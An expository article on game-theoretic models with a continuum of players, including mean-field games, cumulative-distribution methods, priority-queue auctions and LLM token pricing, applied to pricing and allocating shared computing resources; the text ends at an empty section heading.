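# Games with Many Small Players: Mean-Field and Cumulative-Distribution Methods for Pricing and Allocating Computing Resources

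## Replacing many opponents with a distribution

Game theory studies situations in which one participant's best choice depends on what others choose. Textbook games have two or three players, but a cloud provider or a company that sells AI inference (running a trained model to answer requests) may have millions of users, each of whom slows the service for the others by an amount too small to notice. To analyse such markets, economists and engineers often model each player as responding to the distribution of actions across the whole population, rather than to each opponent separately. They then look for a distribution that stays the same when everyone responds to it. These models are called nonatomic games, large games or mean-field games. They suit questions such as what to charge for a congested service or whose job should run first.

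### Players, types and equilibrium

Consider a shared computing service that charges a price p per job. Each user has one job and either joins by submitting it or stays out. The users are the *players*, and joining and staying out are their *actions*. A user's *type* v is the private characteristic that distinguishes that user from others, here the value of getting the job done. Jobs slow each other down, so if a share x of all users join, each joiner bears a delay cost of cx, where the constant c measures how harmful congestion is. A joiner's *payoff* is v − p − cx, and the payoff from staying out is zero.

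A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest available payoff, given what everyone else does. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. The concept goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), which proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has such an equilibrium if players may use *mixed strategies*, which choose actions at random with set probabilities. For cases that fall short of exact equilibrium, *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) uses a player's *regret*, the most that player could gain by switching alone. Every regret is zero in a Nash equilibrium and at most some small number ε in an *approximate equilibrium*.

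Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but finding it is another matter.

### Why a finite game with many players is hard

Even a game with two users can have several equilibria. If the service is free (p = 0), c = 1, and the users have jobs worth 0.6 and 0.7, there are three. Both users lose if both join, because the load is then 1, but if neither joins, either would gain by joining alone at a load of 1/2. In two of the equilibria, therefore, one user joins and the other stays out. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one joins, so the user with the 0.6 job can occupy the service and keep the 0.7 job out. In the third equilibrium, which is in mixed strategies, the 0.6 user joins with probability 0.4 and the 0.7 user with probability 0.2, so the more valuable job runs half as often. Each user's decision depends on a guess about what one particular opponent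 will do.

The number of such guesses grows very quickly with the number of players. A full description of a game lists every player's payoff under every combination of actions, which takes n·kⁿ numbers for n players with k actions each (*Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, 2008). For a hundred users who each either join or stay out, that is more than 10³² numbers.

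*Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) proves that no method can, in general, find an equilibrium by reading only a small part of such a large table. In some games, any algorithm must look up a number of payoffs that grows exponentially with n, even if each player has only two actions and the goal is only that players randomise among actions within a fixed ε of the best. The result counts look-ups instead of computing time, so it does not depend on any unproved conjecture about which problems are hard.

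The communication players need to find an equilibrium can also grow exponentially with n, even if each knows their own payoffs and they can exchange messages, as bidders do in an auction. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves this for games with two actions per player, even when a small fraction of the players are allowed to respond badly. Market procedures rely on exchanging messages too, so none can lead quickly to equilibrium in every large game.

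These are worst-case results for methods that must work for every n-player game. The hard cases are games in which it matters exactly which player takes which action, and most markets have more structure than that.

### Anonymity

The first helpful structure is *anonymity*, which means that a player's payoff depends on their own action and on how many others take each action, but not on who those others are. *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2007) gives the example of a researcher deciding whether to attend a conference, who cares how many colleagues will come. A game is anonymous if swapping two players' actions never changes anyone else's payoff. The congested service is anonymous because a joiner's delay depends on the other joiners only through x.

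Players in an anonymous game can still have different payoff functions. One user's job may be worth ten times another's, and the functions may differ in other ways too. Anonymity requires only that each payoff depend on the other players through how many of them choose each action. This greatly shortens the description of the game. With two actions and n players, each player needs one payoff for each of their own actions and each possible number of others choosing the first action, which makes 2n numbers per player. A game with 100 users therefore takes 20,000 numbers to describe.

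Replacing opponents with a distribution also makes equilibria of finite anonymous games easier to compute when a moderate error is acceptable, but very accurate equilibria may still be hard to find. *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games* (2008) belongs to a line of work by Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou on methods whose running time, for a fixed number of actions and a fixed accuracy, grows only as a power of n. According to *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014), the problem is PPAD-complete when each player has seven actions and the error must shrink exponentially as n grows. This means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find.

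Anonymity can also fail. A company may care whether one particular rival gets capacity. Jobs on a shared machine may slow only the jobs next to them, so a count of all jobs is the wrong measure. Sometimes a weaker form of anonymity still holds. The same conference example allows for colleagues, students and "big shots", with payoffs that depend on how many of each kind attend.

### When no player moves the total

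In a finite anonymous game, each player is still part of the crowd to which the others respond. A user who is already one of k joiners compares v with p + ck/n, while a user considering joining compares it with p + c(k + 1)/n. The difference, c/n, allowed either of the two users above to keep the other out. Players who act differently also face slightly different populations, since each faces everyone except themselves. As a result, the dimension of the problem grows with the number of players, as Carmona and Podczeck (2021) point out in *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games*.

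We now replace the n users with a continuum, the points of the interval from 0 to 1, and measure any group of users by its length, so a single user has length zero. A population in which no single player has positive weight is called *atomless*, or nonatomic. An atom is a part of the population that has positive weight and cannot be divided into smaller parts with positive weight. The economist Robert Aumann argued for this step in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964). He observed that economists had long assumed that each trader in a competitive market had negligible influence, while using models with finitely many traders, in which that influence cannot be negligible. With a continuum, totals become integrals, and changing a function at one point does not change its integral.

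With infinitely many users, removing any one of them leaves the distribution of actions, x, unchanged, so all users face the same x. The game then splits into two easy parts: a decision problem for a single user, who takes x as given, and a condition that the users' decisions together produce x. Martin and Sandholm note that the infinite version of a game is often much easier to solve than the finite one. Aumann compared the approach to fluid mechanics, which describes a fluid without following every molecule.

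This simplification can mislead when a player's influence on the total is the only reason to prefer one action to another. Carmona and Podczeck give a small example in which each of n players picks a number between 0 and 1 and everyone receives the average of all the picks. Picking 1 is always best, because it raises the average. Yet a player who picks 0 forgoes only 1/n, so "everyone picks 0" is an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. In the continuum version, a player's own pick has no effect on the average, so every outcome is an equilibrium, including the worst one. In the congested service, a user has a direct stake, v − p − cx, and the simplification neglects a delay term of size c/n, which can change the decision only of users who were almost indifferent.

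A continuum also cannot represent large players. Aumann gave General Motors as an example, and suggested a mixed model for such markets, with a few significant traders alongside a continuum of small ones. Similarly, a firm that takes a tenth of a provider's capacity shifts the load by itself, so an analyst should model it as a separate player.

### The congested service, solved

Let F be the *cumulative distribution function* (CDF) of values: F(t) is the share of users whose value is at most t. A user joins if v is at least p + cx. The share of users with values of at least t is 1 − F(t), as long as no single value has positive weight, and so the load must satisfy

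x = 1 − F(p + cx).

The load appears on both sides because it is both the cause of the users' decisions and their result. If values are spread uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1, then F(t) = t, the equation becomes x = 1 − p − cx, and for any price between 0 and 1 the solution is

x = (1 − p)/(1 + c).

With free access and c = 1, this gives x = 1/2. A user whose job is worth 0.8 joins and nets 0.3. A user whose job is worth 0.3 would lose 0.2 by joining, so they stay out. The user at exactly 0.5 is indifferent but has zero weight in the distribution. Unlike in the two-user game, who joins is uniquely determined, because all users compare their value with the same number.

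The solution is a fixed point, meaning a load that occurs when all users expect it. If they expect a load of 0.2, everyone with a job worth more than 0.2 joins, and the load is 0.8. If they expect 0.8, only a fifth of them join. Only an expectation of 0.5 proves correct, because exactly half the users then join. The existence of this fixed point does not guarantee that users will come to expect it. If they expected the previous day's load each morning, the load could alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

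### Four ways to describe everyone else

The single number x was enough here because a joiner's payoff depends only on the total load. Other payoffs require a more detailed description of the population. The table lists four ways to describe a population, roughly from least to most detailed, with the form each takes in the free-access service.

| Description | What it contains | Payoffs for which it suffices | Free-access service |
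|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate, x | One number, such as total load or average price | Others matter only through that number: v − p − cx | x = 1/2 |
| CDF of types, F | Share of players with a type at or below each level | Others' actions do not matter: v − p at a posted price | F(v) = v |
| CDF of actions, G | Share of players with an action at or below each level | Standing matters: v − b − c(1 − G(b)) for a bid of b | G = 1/2 at "out", 1 at "join" |
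| Joint distribution | Share of players with each combination of type and action | It matters which types take which actions | Users with v ≥ 1/2 join, the rest stay out |

Carmona and Podczeck remark that in many applications a player needs to know only the mean action of the others, for example in models of firms that choose how much to produce and sell at a common market price. But the aggregate must be the right one. Suppose half the users have jobs of one unit and half have jobs of three. If half the population joins, the average work per user, counting those who stay out, may be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 units, depending on who joins. Delay then depends on total work, which is still a single number but can't be calculated from the number of users who join.

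The CDF of types, F, describes the population before anyone has acted. With no congestion, the share of users who buy at price p is 1 − F(p), which is the demand curve. The mean value alone does not determine demand. At a price of 0.4, 60 per cent of users buy if their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but all of them buy if every user has a value of 0.5, although the mean is the same. With congestion, F alone no longer determines what a user should do, because the cost of joining depends on the others' decisions. It still gives the share of users who would join at any assumed cost t, 1 − F(t), as in the equation for x.

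A user bidding for a place in a queue needs to know their *rank*, or position in the population, which the total of the bids does not determine. A bid of 0.6 goes to the front if everyone else bids 0.5, but has half the population ahead of it if half the users bid 0 and half bid 1, even though the average bid is 0.5 in both cases. The CDF of actions, G, does determine rank, since G(b) is the share of users who bid b or less and 1 − G(b) is the share ahead of a bid of b. The average bid can also be calculated from G, so replacing the aggregate with the CDF loses no information. This method requires actions that can be ordered. For a choice among unordered options, such as three data centres, the list of shares choosing each option serves the same purpose.

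None of this shows which users take which action. A user with short requests may care whether the other jobs in the same service class are short or long, and then payoffs depend on the joint distribution of types and actions. The joint distribution also matters for judging an outcome, even when payoffs don't depend on it. In the free-access service, half the users join, and the jobs that run have a total value of 3/8 per head of population. If the half with the lower-valued jobs had joined instead, F, G and x would have been the same, but the total value would have been 1/8 per head.

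### Where the approach comes from

Traffic researchers used this idea before a formal theory of games with a continuum of players existed. In 1952 the British traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop treated cars as a flow that could shift between routes in infinitesimal amounts. He distinguished an equilibrium, in which all routes in use take equally long and any unused route would take longer, from the efficient division of traffic, which minimises the average journey time. Drivers who choose their own routes tend towards the equilibrium, which can differ from the efficient division because drivers ignore the delay they impose on others. The free-access service has the same defect, which a toll can correct.

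When Aumann's paper on markets appeared twelve years later, Aumann could name only a handful of earlier models with a continuum of players, and credited John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley with pioneering them. The main theorem concerns two ideas of a stable market. One is competitive equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand. The other is the *core*, the set of allocations that no group of traders could improve on by trading only among themselves. The two coincide when there is a continuum of traders, but usually not in finite markets. Aumann took this as evidence that the continuum expresses an economic idea and is more than a convenience. That seems right, but the theorem also warns that a result can hold in the limit and fail for every actual number of traders. Aumann (1964), in *Existence of Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, added that a competitive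 equilibrium exists in such a market even when traders' preferences lack convexity (roughly, a taste for mixtures over extremes), whereas a finite market without convexity can have no equilibrium.

Aumann's traders respond to prices. Schmeidler's *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (1973) extended Nash's existence theorem to games with a continuum of players, and described an equilibrium as a function that assigns an action to each player. Andreu Mas-Colell's *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984) restated the model in terms of distributions, which made existence proofs much shorter. An equilibrium is then a joint distribution of characteristics and actions that meets two conditions: characteristics occur in the same proportions as in the population, and, with probability one, a player's action is a best response to the overall distribution of actions. For the free-access service, the first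 condition means that values are uniform, and the second that users join when v exceeds 1/2.

The shorter proofs come with a loss of detail. Carmona (2005) points out in *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell* that an equilibrium distribution shows what fraction of the players with a given characteristic take a given action, but not what each player does. A provider planning capacity seldom needs more than these fractions. Carmona also proved that the two formulations yield the same equilibrium distributions of actions when the set of possible actions is finite or countably infinite. A choice between joining and staying out meets this condition because it has only two actions.

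*Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, by Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber (1985), uses a similar object for games in which players do not know each other's types, as in a sealed-bid auction. A strategy in these games can be a joint distribution of a player's type and action. The mathematics is close to Mas-Colell's because one opponent whose type is drawn at random from F can be described in much the same way as a whole population whose types follow F.

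All these models concern a single decision. The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal published a version with repeated decisions in 1988. In 2006 and 2007, two groups independently developed the theory of *mean-field games*: Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions in mathematics, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines in engineering. In these games, each player's state, such as a backlog of unfinished jobs, changes over time and partly by chance. One equation describes the individual's best plan, another describes how the population changes, and both must hold at once. The name comes from physics, where a mean field replaces the separate forces of a great many particles.

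## Ordering the players and solving for the cumulative distribution

Users of the congested service had only two actions, so a single cut-off value described what everyone did. A user bidding for a place in a queue can bid any amount, so an equilibrium must specify a bid b(v) for every value v. Each user's best bid depends on G, the distribution of everyone else's bids. The problem is much easier if users with higher values always bid more. Users then have the same order by bid as by value, and an analyst can work out that order from F before anyone bids.

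### Why higher types take higher actions

Players can be ordered by type under *single crossing*, which means that if one type prefers a higher action to a lower one, all higher types do too. As the type rises, the gain from switching to the higher action can therefore cross zero only once, from below. For a smooth payoff u, it is enough that the benefit of slightly raising the action b never falls as the type v rises (∂²u/∂b∂v ≥ 0). The congested service meets the condition because the gain from joining, v − p − cx, rises one for one with v.

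Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria*, built a theory of equilibrium on this condition. It covers games with finitely many players who each know only their own type, such as sealed-bid auctions. Single crossing has to hold only when the opponents' actions never fall as their types rise. Each player then has a best response that never falls with type, so an analyst can search for an equilibrium among such strategies alone. If there are only a few possible actions, each strategy is a step function, described completely by the types at which it steps up. With five possible bids, that takes four numbers per player. In the congested service, the strategy has one step, at v = p + cx.

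The queue serves users in order of their bids, highest first, and all users pay their bids. A user who bids b receives a payoff of vG(b) − b, where G(b) is the share of users they outrank and v is the value to them of moving from the very back of the queue to the very front. Raising a bid by a given amount costs every user the same, but the places gained are worth more to a user with a higher v, so single crossing holds whatever the other users do.

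A short argument confirms that bids rise with value. Let b be the best bid for a user with value v, and b′ the best bid for a user with a higher value v′. Neither gains by copying the other, so

vG(b) − b ≥ vG(b′) − b′ and v′G(b′) − b′ ≥ v′G(b) − b.

Adding the two inequalities gives (v′ − v)(G(b′) − G(b)) ≥ 0. The user with the higher value therefore outranks at least as many others as the user with the lower value, and also bids at least as much, because nobody pays more for a rank they could get with a lower bid.

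Single crossing in this form still allows a type to be indifferent between several actions, and Athey notes that some best responses may then fall with type over a range. A strict version of the condition removes this problem. For contests with many players and many prizes, Olszewski and Siegel (2016) show that each type then has just one optimal bid in the limit, and that this bid varies continuously with type and never falls as type rises. *Large Contests without Single Crossing* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2015) drops the condition and still approximates the equilibria of large contests by simpler one-person problems, but more of these problems qualify and the approximation is weaker.

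### One equation instead of a strategy for everyone

Suppose that b(v) is strictly increasing. The users who bid at most b(v) are then exactly the users whose value is at most v, so

G(b(v)) = F(v).

Both unknown functions are on the left side of the equation. A user whose value is higher than that of 70 per cent of the population will outrank 70 per cent of the queue whatever the bids turn out to be, so only the size of the bids remains to be found.

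Choosing a bid now amounts to choosing which other user to imitate. A user with value v who bids like a user with value t receives vF(t) − b(t). Let f be the density of F, the rate at which F rises, so that the share of users with values in a narrow band of width dt is f(t)dt. The imitator's payoff changes with t at the rate vf(t) − b′(t). In equilibrium a user cannot do better than make the bid meant for their own value, so this rate must be zero at t = v:

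b′(v) = v f(v).

The user with the lowest value outranks nobody and so bids nothing. Adding up the increments from there gives

b(v) = ∫₀ᵛ x f(x) dx.

A zero rate of change alone does not rule out a minimum or a merely local maximum. Substituting the solution back in shows that the payoff from imitating t changes at the rate (v − t)f(t). This rate is positive when t is below v and negative when t is above v, so a player does best by imitating themselves. Bidding above b(1), the highest bid in use, costs more and gains no further places.

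If values are uniform on [0,1], then f = 1 and b(v) = v²/2. Bids run from 0 to 1/2, with G(b) = √(2b). A user with a value of 0.6 bids 0.18, outranks 60 per cent of the others and nets 0.18. They would net 0.175 if they bid either 0.245, like a user with a value of 0.7, or 0.125, like a user with a value of 0.5.

### Who gains from the auction

The provider's revenue per user is the average of v²/2, which is 1/6. The gross value of the ordering, before payments, is the average of v · v, which is 1/3. In a free, randomly ordered queue, each user outranks half the others on average, and the gross value is 1/4. Bidding raises the gross value by a third, but users pay half of that value to the provider.

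| | Gross value per user | Kept by the provider | Net for v = 0.2 | Net for v = 0.5 | Net for v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free random order | 1/4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Bidding | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Bidding, revenue shared equally | 1/3 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.292 | 0.667 |

A user with value v nets v²/2 under bidding and v/2 under random order, so everyone with a value strictly between 0 and 1 is worse off under bidding. Users with values of exactly 0 or 1 are indifferent. Users still bid because anyone who bids nothing while others bid goes last and receives nothing. High participation in a priority auction is therefore not evidence that users want one.

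The result that nobody gains depends on the uniform distribution. If low values are more common, users with high values can pass many others cheaply. For example, if F(v) = √v, the bid is v^(3/2)/3, and the quarter of users with values above 9/16 prefer the auction to a random order even if the provider keeps the money.

Returning the revenue in equal shares makes every user better off than under random order, for any distribution with some spread in values. The median user gains least, by the average bid minus their own. The average bid is always higher than the median user's because bids rise more steeply at higher ranks, where each further place costs what it is worth to the user who holds it. In the uniform case the difference is 1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24. The refund does not distort the bidding, because in an atomless population no one's bid affects the size of the refund. Some users can still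 do worse than under a first-come, first-served queue. In the uniform case, a user with a value of 0.9 who is already at the front of the queue gets 0.9, but would net only about 0.57 from the auction and refund together.

### The bid equals the harm to others

The formula for b(v) also measures the harm that a user's priority does to other people. Suppose a user with value v, in a queue with n others, drops to the back. Everyone that user had outranked now outranks one more person. For someone with value x, this is worth x/n. There are about n f(x)dx users with values close to x, so together the users below v gain

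∫₀ᵛ x f(x) dx,

which is exactly b(v). The users above v were already ahead and are unaffected. In the continuum, then, users who pay their own bids pay the congestion externality, although each of them is only trying to get a good place cheaply.

A provider could also charge for the externality directly, using the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Users would report their values, and the provider would order them and charge each user for the value the others lose because of that user's priority. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses VCG in a design for ordering requests to a language model, with value likewise proportional to the share of requests outranked. In the continuum, both methods produce the same order and the same payments. Under VCG, users do best by reporting honestly and don't need to know anything about the other users, but a user working out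 b(v) must know F or have learned from experience what a given place costs.

In a small queue the payments differ too. A user with a value of 0.8 who faces two others, with values of 0.1 and 0.3, imposes a harm of (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2 on them. The user's equilibrium bid is 0.32, because the user must bid without knowing who else is in the queue. If the others' values are independent draws from F, the bid equals the average harm over all the queues the user might face, and the harm in any particular queue approaches this average as the queue grows.

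A charge equal to the harm should also discourage users whose jobs are worth less than the delay they would impose. Hassin (1995), in *Decentralized Regulation of a Queue*, showed that bidding for priority can produce both the socially optimal flow of arrivals and the optimal order of service. The result assumes that all customers' service times follow the same exponential distribution. If one user's job is known to take twice as long as another's, it also delays those behind it for twice as long, and a bid for rank alone no longer reflects the harm. An efficient order of service also doesn't guarantee efficient capacity, since the service rate that maximises profit in Hassin's model is at or below the socially optimal one.

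### When an assumption fails

The derivation uses four assumptions, some much more important than others: types are one-dimensional, F has no atoms, no two groups of users tie, and b(v) is differentiable.

An atom in F means that a whole group of users has exactly the same value. Suppose everyone's value is 0.5. They cannot all make the same bid, since any one of them could pass the entire crowd by adding a tiny amount. Instead the bids must spread out until all of them are equally good, which happens when they are uniform between 0 and 1/2. Every user then nets zero, compared with 0.25 in a random queue, and the provider collects the full value of the service without improving the order at all. The identity G(b(v)) = F(v) fails here because users with the same value have different ranks. The remedy is to work with ranks instead of values. If v(s) is the value of the user at rank s, the bid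 at rank q is

b(q) = ∫₀^q v(s) ds,

which gives q/2 in this example and agrees with the earlier formula when F has no atoms.

Ties cannot last when users are free to bid any amount, for the same reason that identical users cannot all bid alike. But rules can force ties. Suppose that values are uniform again, but the provider caps bids at 1/4 and places tied users in random order. The upper half of the users then all bid 1/4 and outrank three quarters of the queue on average. The lower half still bid v²/2, which reaches only 1/8, so no one bids between 1/8 and 1/4. A user with a value of 0.6 can expect to outrank 75% of users, a share that equals neither F, which is 0.6, nor G, which is 1. Single crossing still holds, so bids never fall as values rise. They jump at the value where a user is indifferent between the cap and the best lower bid. Here that value is 0.5, and the user nets 1/8 either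 way.

Differentiability turns out to be a conclusion more than an assumption. Take two users with values v < t. Because neither wants to imitate the other,

v[F(t) − F(v)] ≤ b(t) − b(v) ≤ t[F(t) − F(v)].

Dividing by t − v and letting t approach v shows that the slope of b is v f(v) wherever F has a density. Where the density changes abruptly, b has a kink, but the integral is still correct. The differential equation fails only where b jumps, as it does under the cap.

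### Types with several dimensions

The assumption of a one-dimensional type is the hardest to drop. Suppose a chatbot operator gains 0.5 from outranking at least 90 per cent of the queue and nothing from any lower rank, while a company preparing overnight reports gains 0.3 from outranking half the queue and nothing more from a higher rank. If it takes a bid of 0.1 to outrank half and 0.4 to outrank 90 per cent, the operator bids 0.4 and the company 0.1. If outranking 90 per cent instead takes 0.6, the operator bids nothing and the company still bids 0.1. Which of them bids more therefore depends on G, which the analyst is trying to find. The analyst cannot order these two users in advance, so F(v) has no meaning for them.

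Users who differ in more than one way can sometimes still be ordered by a single number, or *scalar index*. Suppose users differ both in how much they gain from priority, h, and in how much a unit of money is worth to them, k, so that the payoff is hG(b) − kb. Dividing by k does not change anyone's best bid, and leaves θG(b) − b with θ = h/k. All the earlier results then apply with θ in place of v and the distribution of θ in place of F. However, a user with a higher index does not always gain more from priority. A start-up short of cash with h = 0.6 and k = 2 has an index of 0.3, so it ranks behind a richer firm with h = 0.4, k = 1 and an index of 0.4. Sorting by θ maximises value measured in money, which may not be the value a public provider cares about.

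A less obvious index appears in Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*. Their users have a continuum of tasks and a separate willingness to pay for accuracy in each one, so a type is an entire function. A simplified version with one kind of token shows how the reduction works. Suppose that spending x tokens on task i is worth wᵢxᵃ to the user, with a between 0 and 1 so that returns diminish. A user with X tokens does best to divide them among tasks in proportion to wᵢ^(1/(1−a)), whatever X is. The total value of the tokens is then θXᵃ, where

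θ = (∫ wᵢ^(1/(1−a)) di)^(1−a).

The details of the tasks affect the value of a token budget only through θ. With a = 1/2, a user who values every task at 0.4 has the same θ, 0.4, as a user who values a quarter of the tasks at 0.8 and the rest at zero. Both gain the same from any number of tokens and choose the same item from any menu. The full model has separate exponents for input tokens, output tokens and fine-tuning tokens, which adapt the model to the user's needs, but the task details still reduce to θ in the same way.

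The seller therefore has to screen buyers on only one number instead of an entire function. In an example from the paper, the value w of a useful task and the share s of tasks that are useful are independent and uniform, so the CDF of the index is 2θ − θ². The most profitable menu excludes everyone with an index below 1/3, which is five ninths of the population. Only the ninth with the highest index buy any fine-tuning.

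The reduction depends on what the seller can control. If the contract also specifies how many tokens go to each task, the seller can distinguish the two users with an index of 0.4. The best menu in that example then excludes every user whose value per task is below 1/2, so it serves the user with a few tasks worth 0.8 but not the one with many tasks worth 0.4. Bergemann and colleagues put the seller's profit at about 0.101 in this case, compared with 0.090 when the contract can specify only token totals. They also show that the binding incentive constraints no longer follow a single order.

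The index also depends on the technology. If returns diminish at different rates in different tasks, the best way to divide a budget changes with its size. For example, if X tokens are worth X^0.2 to one user and X^0.8 to another, the first user gains more from an extra token only when X is below about 0.1. Neither user has the higher demand at every budget, so single crossing fails.

*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) derives a scalar index for each buyer by assuming a homogeneous production technology, which means roughly that scaling up all the tokens by some factor scales the value by a fixed power of that factor. The best contracts are committed-spending contracts, in which a buyer pays for a budget and divides it among classes of tokens priced at marginal cost. *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), an interview with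 Smolin, compares these contracts with subscriptions such as Anthropic's plans at $20 to $200 a month, which differ mainly in how much computing a subscriber may use. The resemblance is only weak evidence for the index, because the theory can accommodate flat per-token prices too. The same interview attributes the flat prices that developers pay to providers' putting growth ahead of profit. A sharper test would be whether users with very different tasks but equal estimated indices choose the same plan.

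An index that works for one product may also fail for another. Users in the token model do not slow each other down, and they choose from a menu instead of competing for rank. Suppose the two users with an index of 0.4 joined the queue, each making one bid that covers all their tasks, with a gain from priority proportional to w on each useful task. Each user's bid then depends on the average value across their tasks, which is 0.4 for the user with many tasks and 0.2 for the user with few. The user with many tasks therefore outbids the other for priority, even though they are identical as buyers of tokens.

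### Sorting as a transport problem

The queue gives higher ranks to users with higher values, and no other assignment creates more gross value. If two users with values 0.2 and 0.8 fill two places with ranks 0.3 and 0.9, the sorted assignment creates a gross value of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78, and the reverse creates 0.42. Switching any reversed pair into sorted order adds the difference in their values times the difference in their ranks. For uniform values, gross value is 1/3 in sorted order, 1/4 in random order and 1/6 in reverse order.

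This is a simple case of *optimal transport*, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the lowest total cost, such as the output of factories to the needs of shops. Blanchet and Carlier (2012), in *Optimal transport and Cournot-Nash equilibria*, connect it to games with a continuum of players. In the games they consider, each player's cost splits into one part that depends on the player's type and action and another that depends on the action and the population's behaviour. They prove that any equilibrium minimises the average of the first part over all ways of distributing the same actions among the same players.

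The payoff vG(b) − b does not split this way, because v multiplies a term that depends on the population. It does split if the action is the rank r, sold at a price P(r) set by the bidding. The payoff is then vr − P(r), and for uniform values P(r) = r²/2. The equilibrium is optimal because no reassignment of ranks can raise total value. Reassigning ranks leaves total payments unchanged, since the same ranks sell at the same prices. If it raised total value, at least one user would therefore be better off with the new rank at its price, and would already have chosen it.

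When types and actions lie on a line, Blanchet and Carlier use the fact that the optimal action never decreases as the type increases, provided the cost is a strictly convex function of the distance between them. The queue meets this condition because the averages of v² and r² are the same for every assignment, so maximising the average of vr is the same as minimising the average of (v − r)²/2.

Transport theory remains useful when types have several dimensions and no order exists. Suppose a user values rank r at v₁r + v₂r², where a large v₂ means that places near the front matter most. Some pairs of users have no fixed order, because one gains more from leaving the back of the queue and the other gains more from reaching the front. Blanchet and Carlier's generalised single-crossing condition requires the values of any two actions to respond differently to small changes in type. It holds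 here because a small increase in v₁ raises the value of rank r in proportion to r, and a small increase in v₂ raises it in proportion to r², so no two ranks respond alike. If the types are spread smoothly over a connected region, almost every user then has one definite rank in equilibrium. Finding that rank requires solving the transport problem for the whole population, because a one-dimensional F no longer determines it.

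## Checking continuity, existence and uniqueness

In the models so far, the equilibrium came from an equation with exactly one solution. Other models have no equilibrium, or several, and a numerical solver may return an answer in either case without warning. Two checks before computing usually determine whether an equilibrium exists and is unique. The first is whether payoffs change gradually as the population's behaviour changes, and the second is whether an action becomes more or less attractive as more players take it.

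### What the existence theorems assume

Schmeidler proved two existence theorems for a continuum of players who choose from a finite list of actions. Both require payoffs to be continuous, so that a slight change in the population's behaviour never causes a large change in anyone's payoff. Under the first theorem, an equilibrium exists if players may randomise, even if they care about what particular groups of others do. Under the second, if players care only about the share of the whole population taking each action, an equilibrium exists in *pure strategies*, which involve no randomising. Players don't need to randomise in the second case because a continuum can be divided in any proportion, so 30 per cent of users can join for certain instead of every user joining with probability 0.3.

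Nash's theorem for finite games follows from the same approach. The proof replaces each of the n players with a block of small players who all have that player's payoffs, which depend on the shares of each action within the other blocks. If 30 per cent of a block take some action in a pure-strategy equilibrium, the original player takes it with probability 0.3.

Mas-Colell's version of the theorem, in *On a theorem of Schmeidler*, also covers infinite sets of actions, such as all bids from 0 to 1. An equilibrium distribution always exists if payoffs are continuous in the player's own action and in the distribution of everyone's actions. However, Carmona's result that the same behaviour can also be described player by player covers only finite and countably infinite sets of actions. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) cites counterexamples for larger sets, where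 no assignment of actions to players is an equilibrium.

A simple example shows how an equilibrium can fail to exist. Suppose there is one user for each time t between 0 and 1, who must run a job at time t in either the morning or the afternoon, and that equilibrium requires equal morning and afternoon loads over every interval of time, however short. A distribution can meet this requirement by giving the morning and afternoon equal weight at each t. An assignment of individual users cannot, because there is only one user at each t and no measurable rule (one for which the shares are well defined) divides every interval exactly in half. *Regularity properties of distributions of correspondences without countable generation* (2025) restores existence by assuming a richer population in which, roughly, every group of players contains subgroups that cannot be identified from the players' characteristics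 alone. A provider with a million users can ignore the problem, because assigning every other user to the morning makes the loads close enough to equal.

The assumption that players know the true distribution matters more in practice. Khan and colleagues consider it too limiting now that software selects much of what people see. *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (2020), which Schmeidler co-wrote, proves that approximate equilibria exist when players respond to estimates based on the feedback they get. A user who knows only their own response times is such a player.

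### What continuity in the distribution means

Continuity requires a definition of when two distributions are close. The usual one is *weak convergence*, in which a sequence of distributions converges to a limit if the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under the limit. For actions on a line, this means that the CDFs converge at every point where the limiting CDF has no jump. *Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games* (Lacker and Ramanan, 2017) requires payoffs to be bounded and continuous in this sense. Its examples include entry games, in which the payoff from entering a market has one part that depends on the player's type and another that falls as more players enter. The congested service is an entry game, with v as the first part and −p − cx as the second. Its payoff is continuous because a small change in the load changes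 the delay only slightly.

The bidding queue from the previous section isn't continuous. If everyone else bids slightly more than 0.5, a user who bids 0.5 outranks nobody, however small the difference. If everyone else bids exactly 0.5, the user ties with them and, if the provider breaks ties at random, outranks half the queue on average. The user's payoff therefore jumps by v/2. Lacker and Ramanan exclude many auctions from their results because a bidder's payoff also jumps when their bid becomes the highest. The queue still has an equilibrium, which the previous section calculated. Continuity is sufficient for existence but not necessary, so an analyst whose model lacks it needs another way to prove that an equilibrium exists.

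### Where the proof uses continuity, and how it can fail

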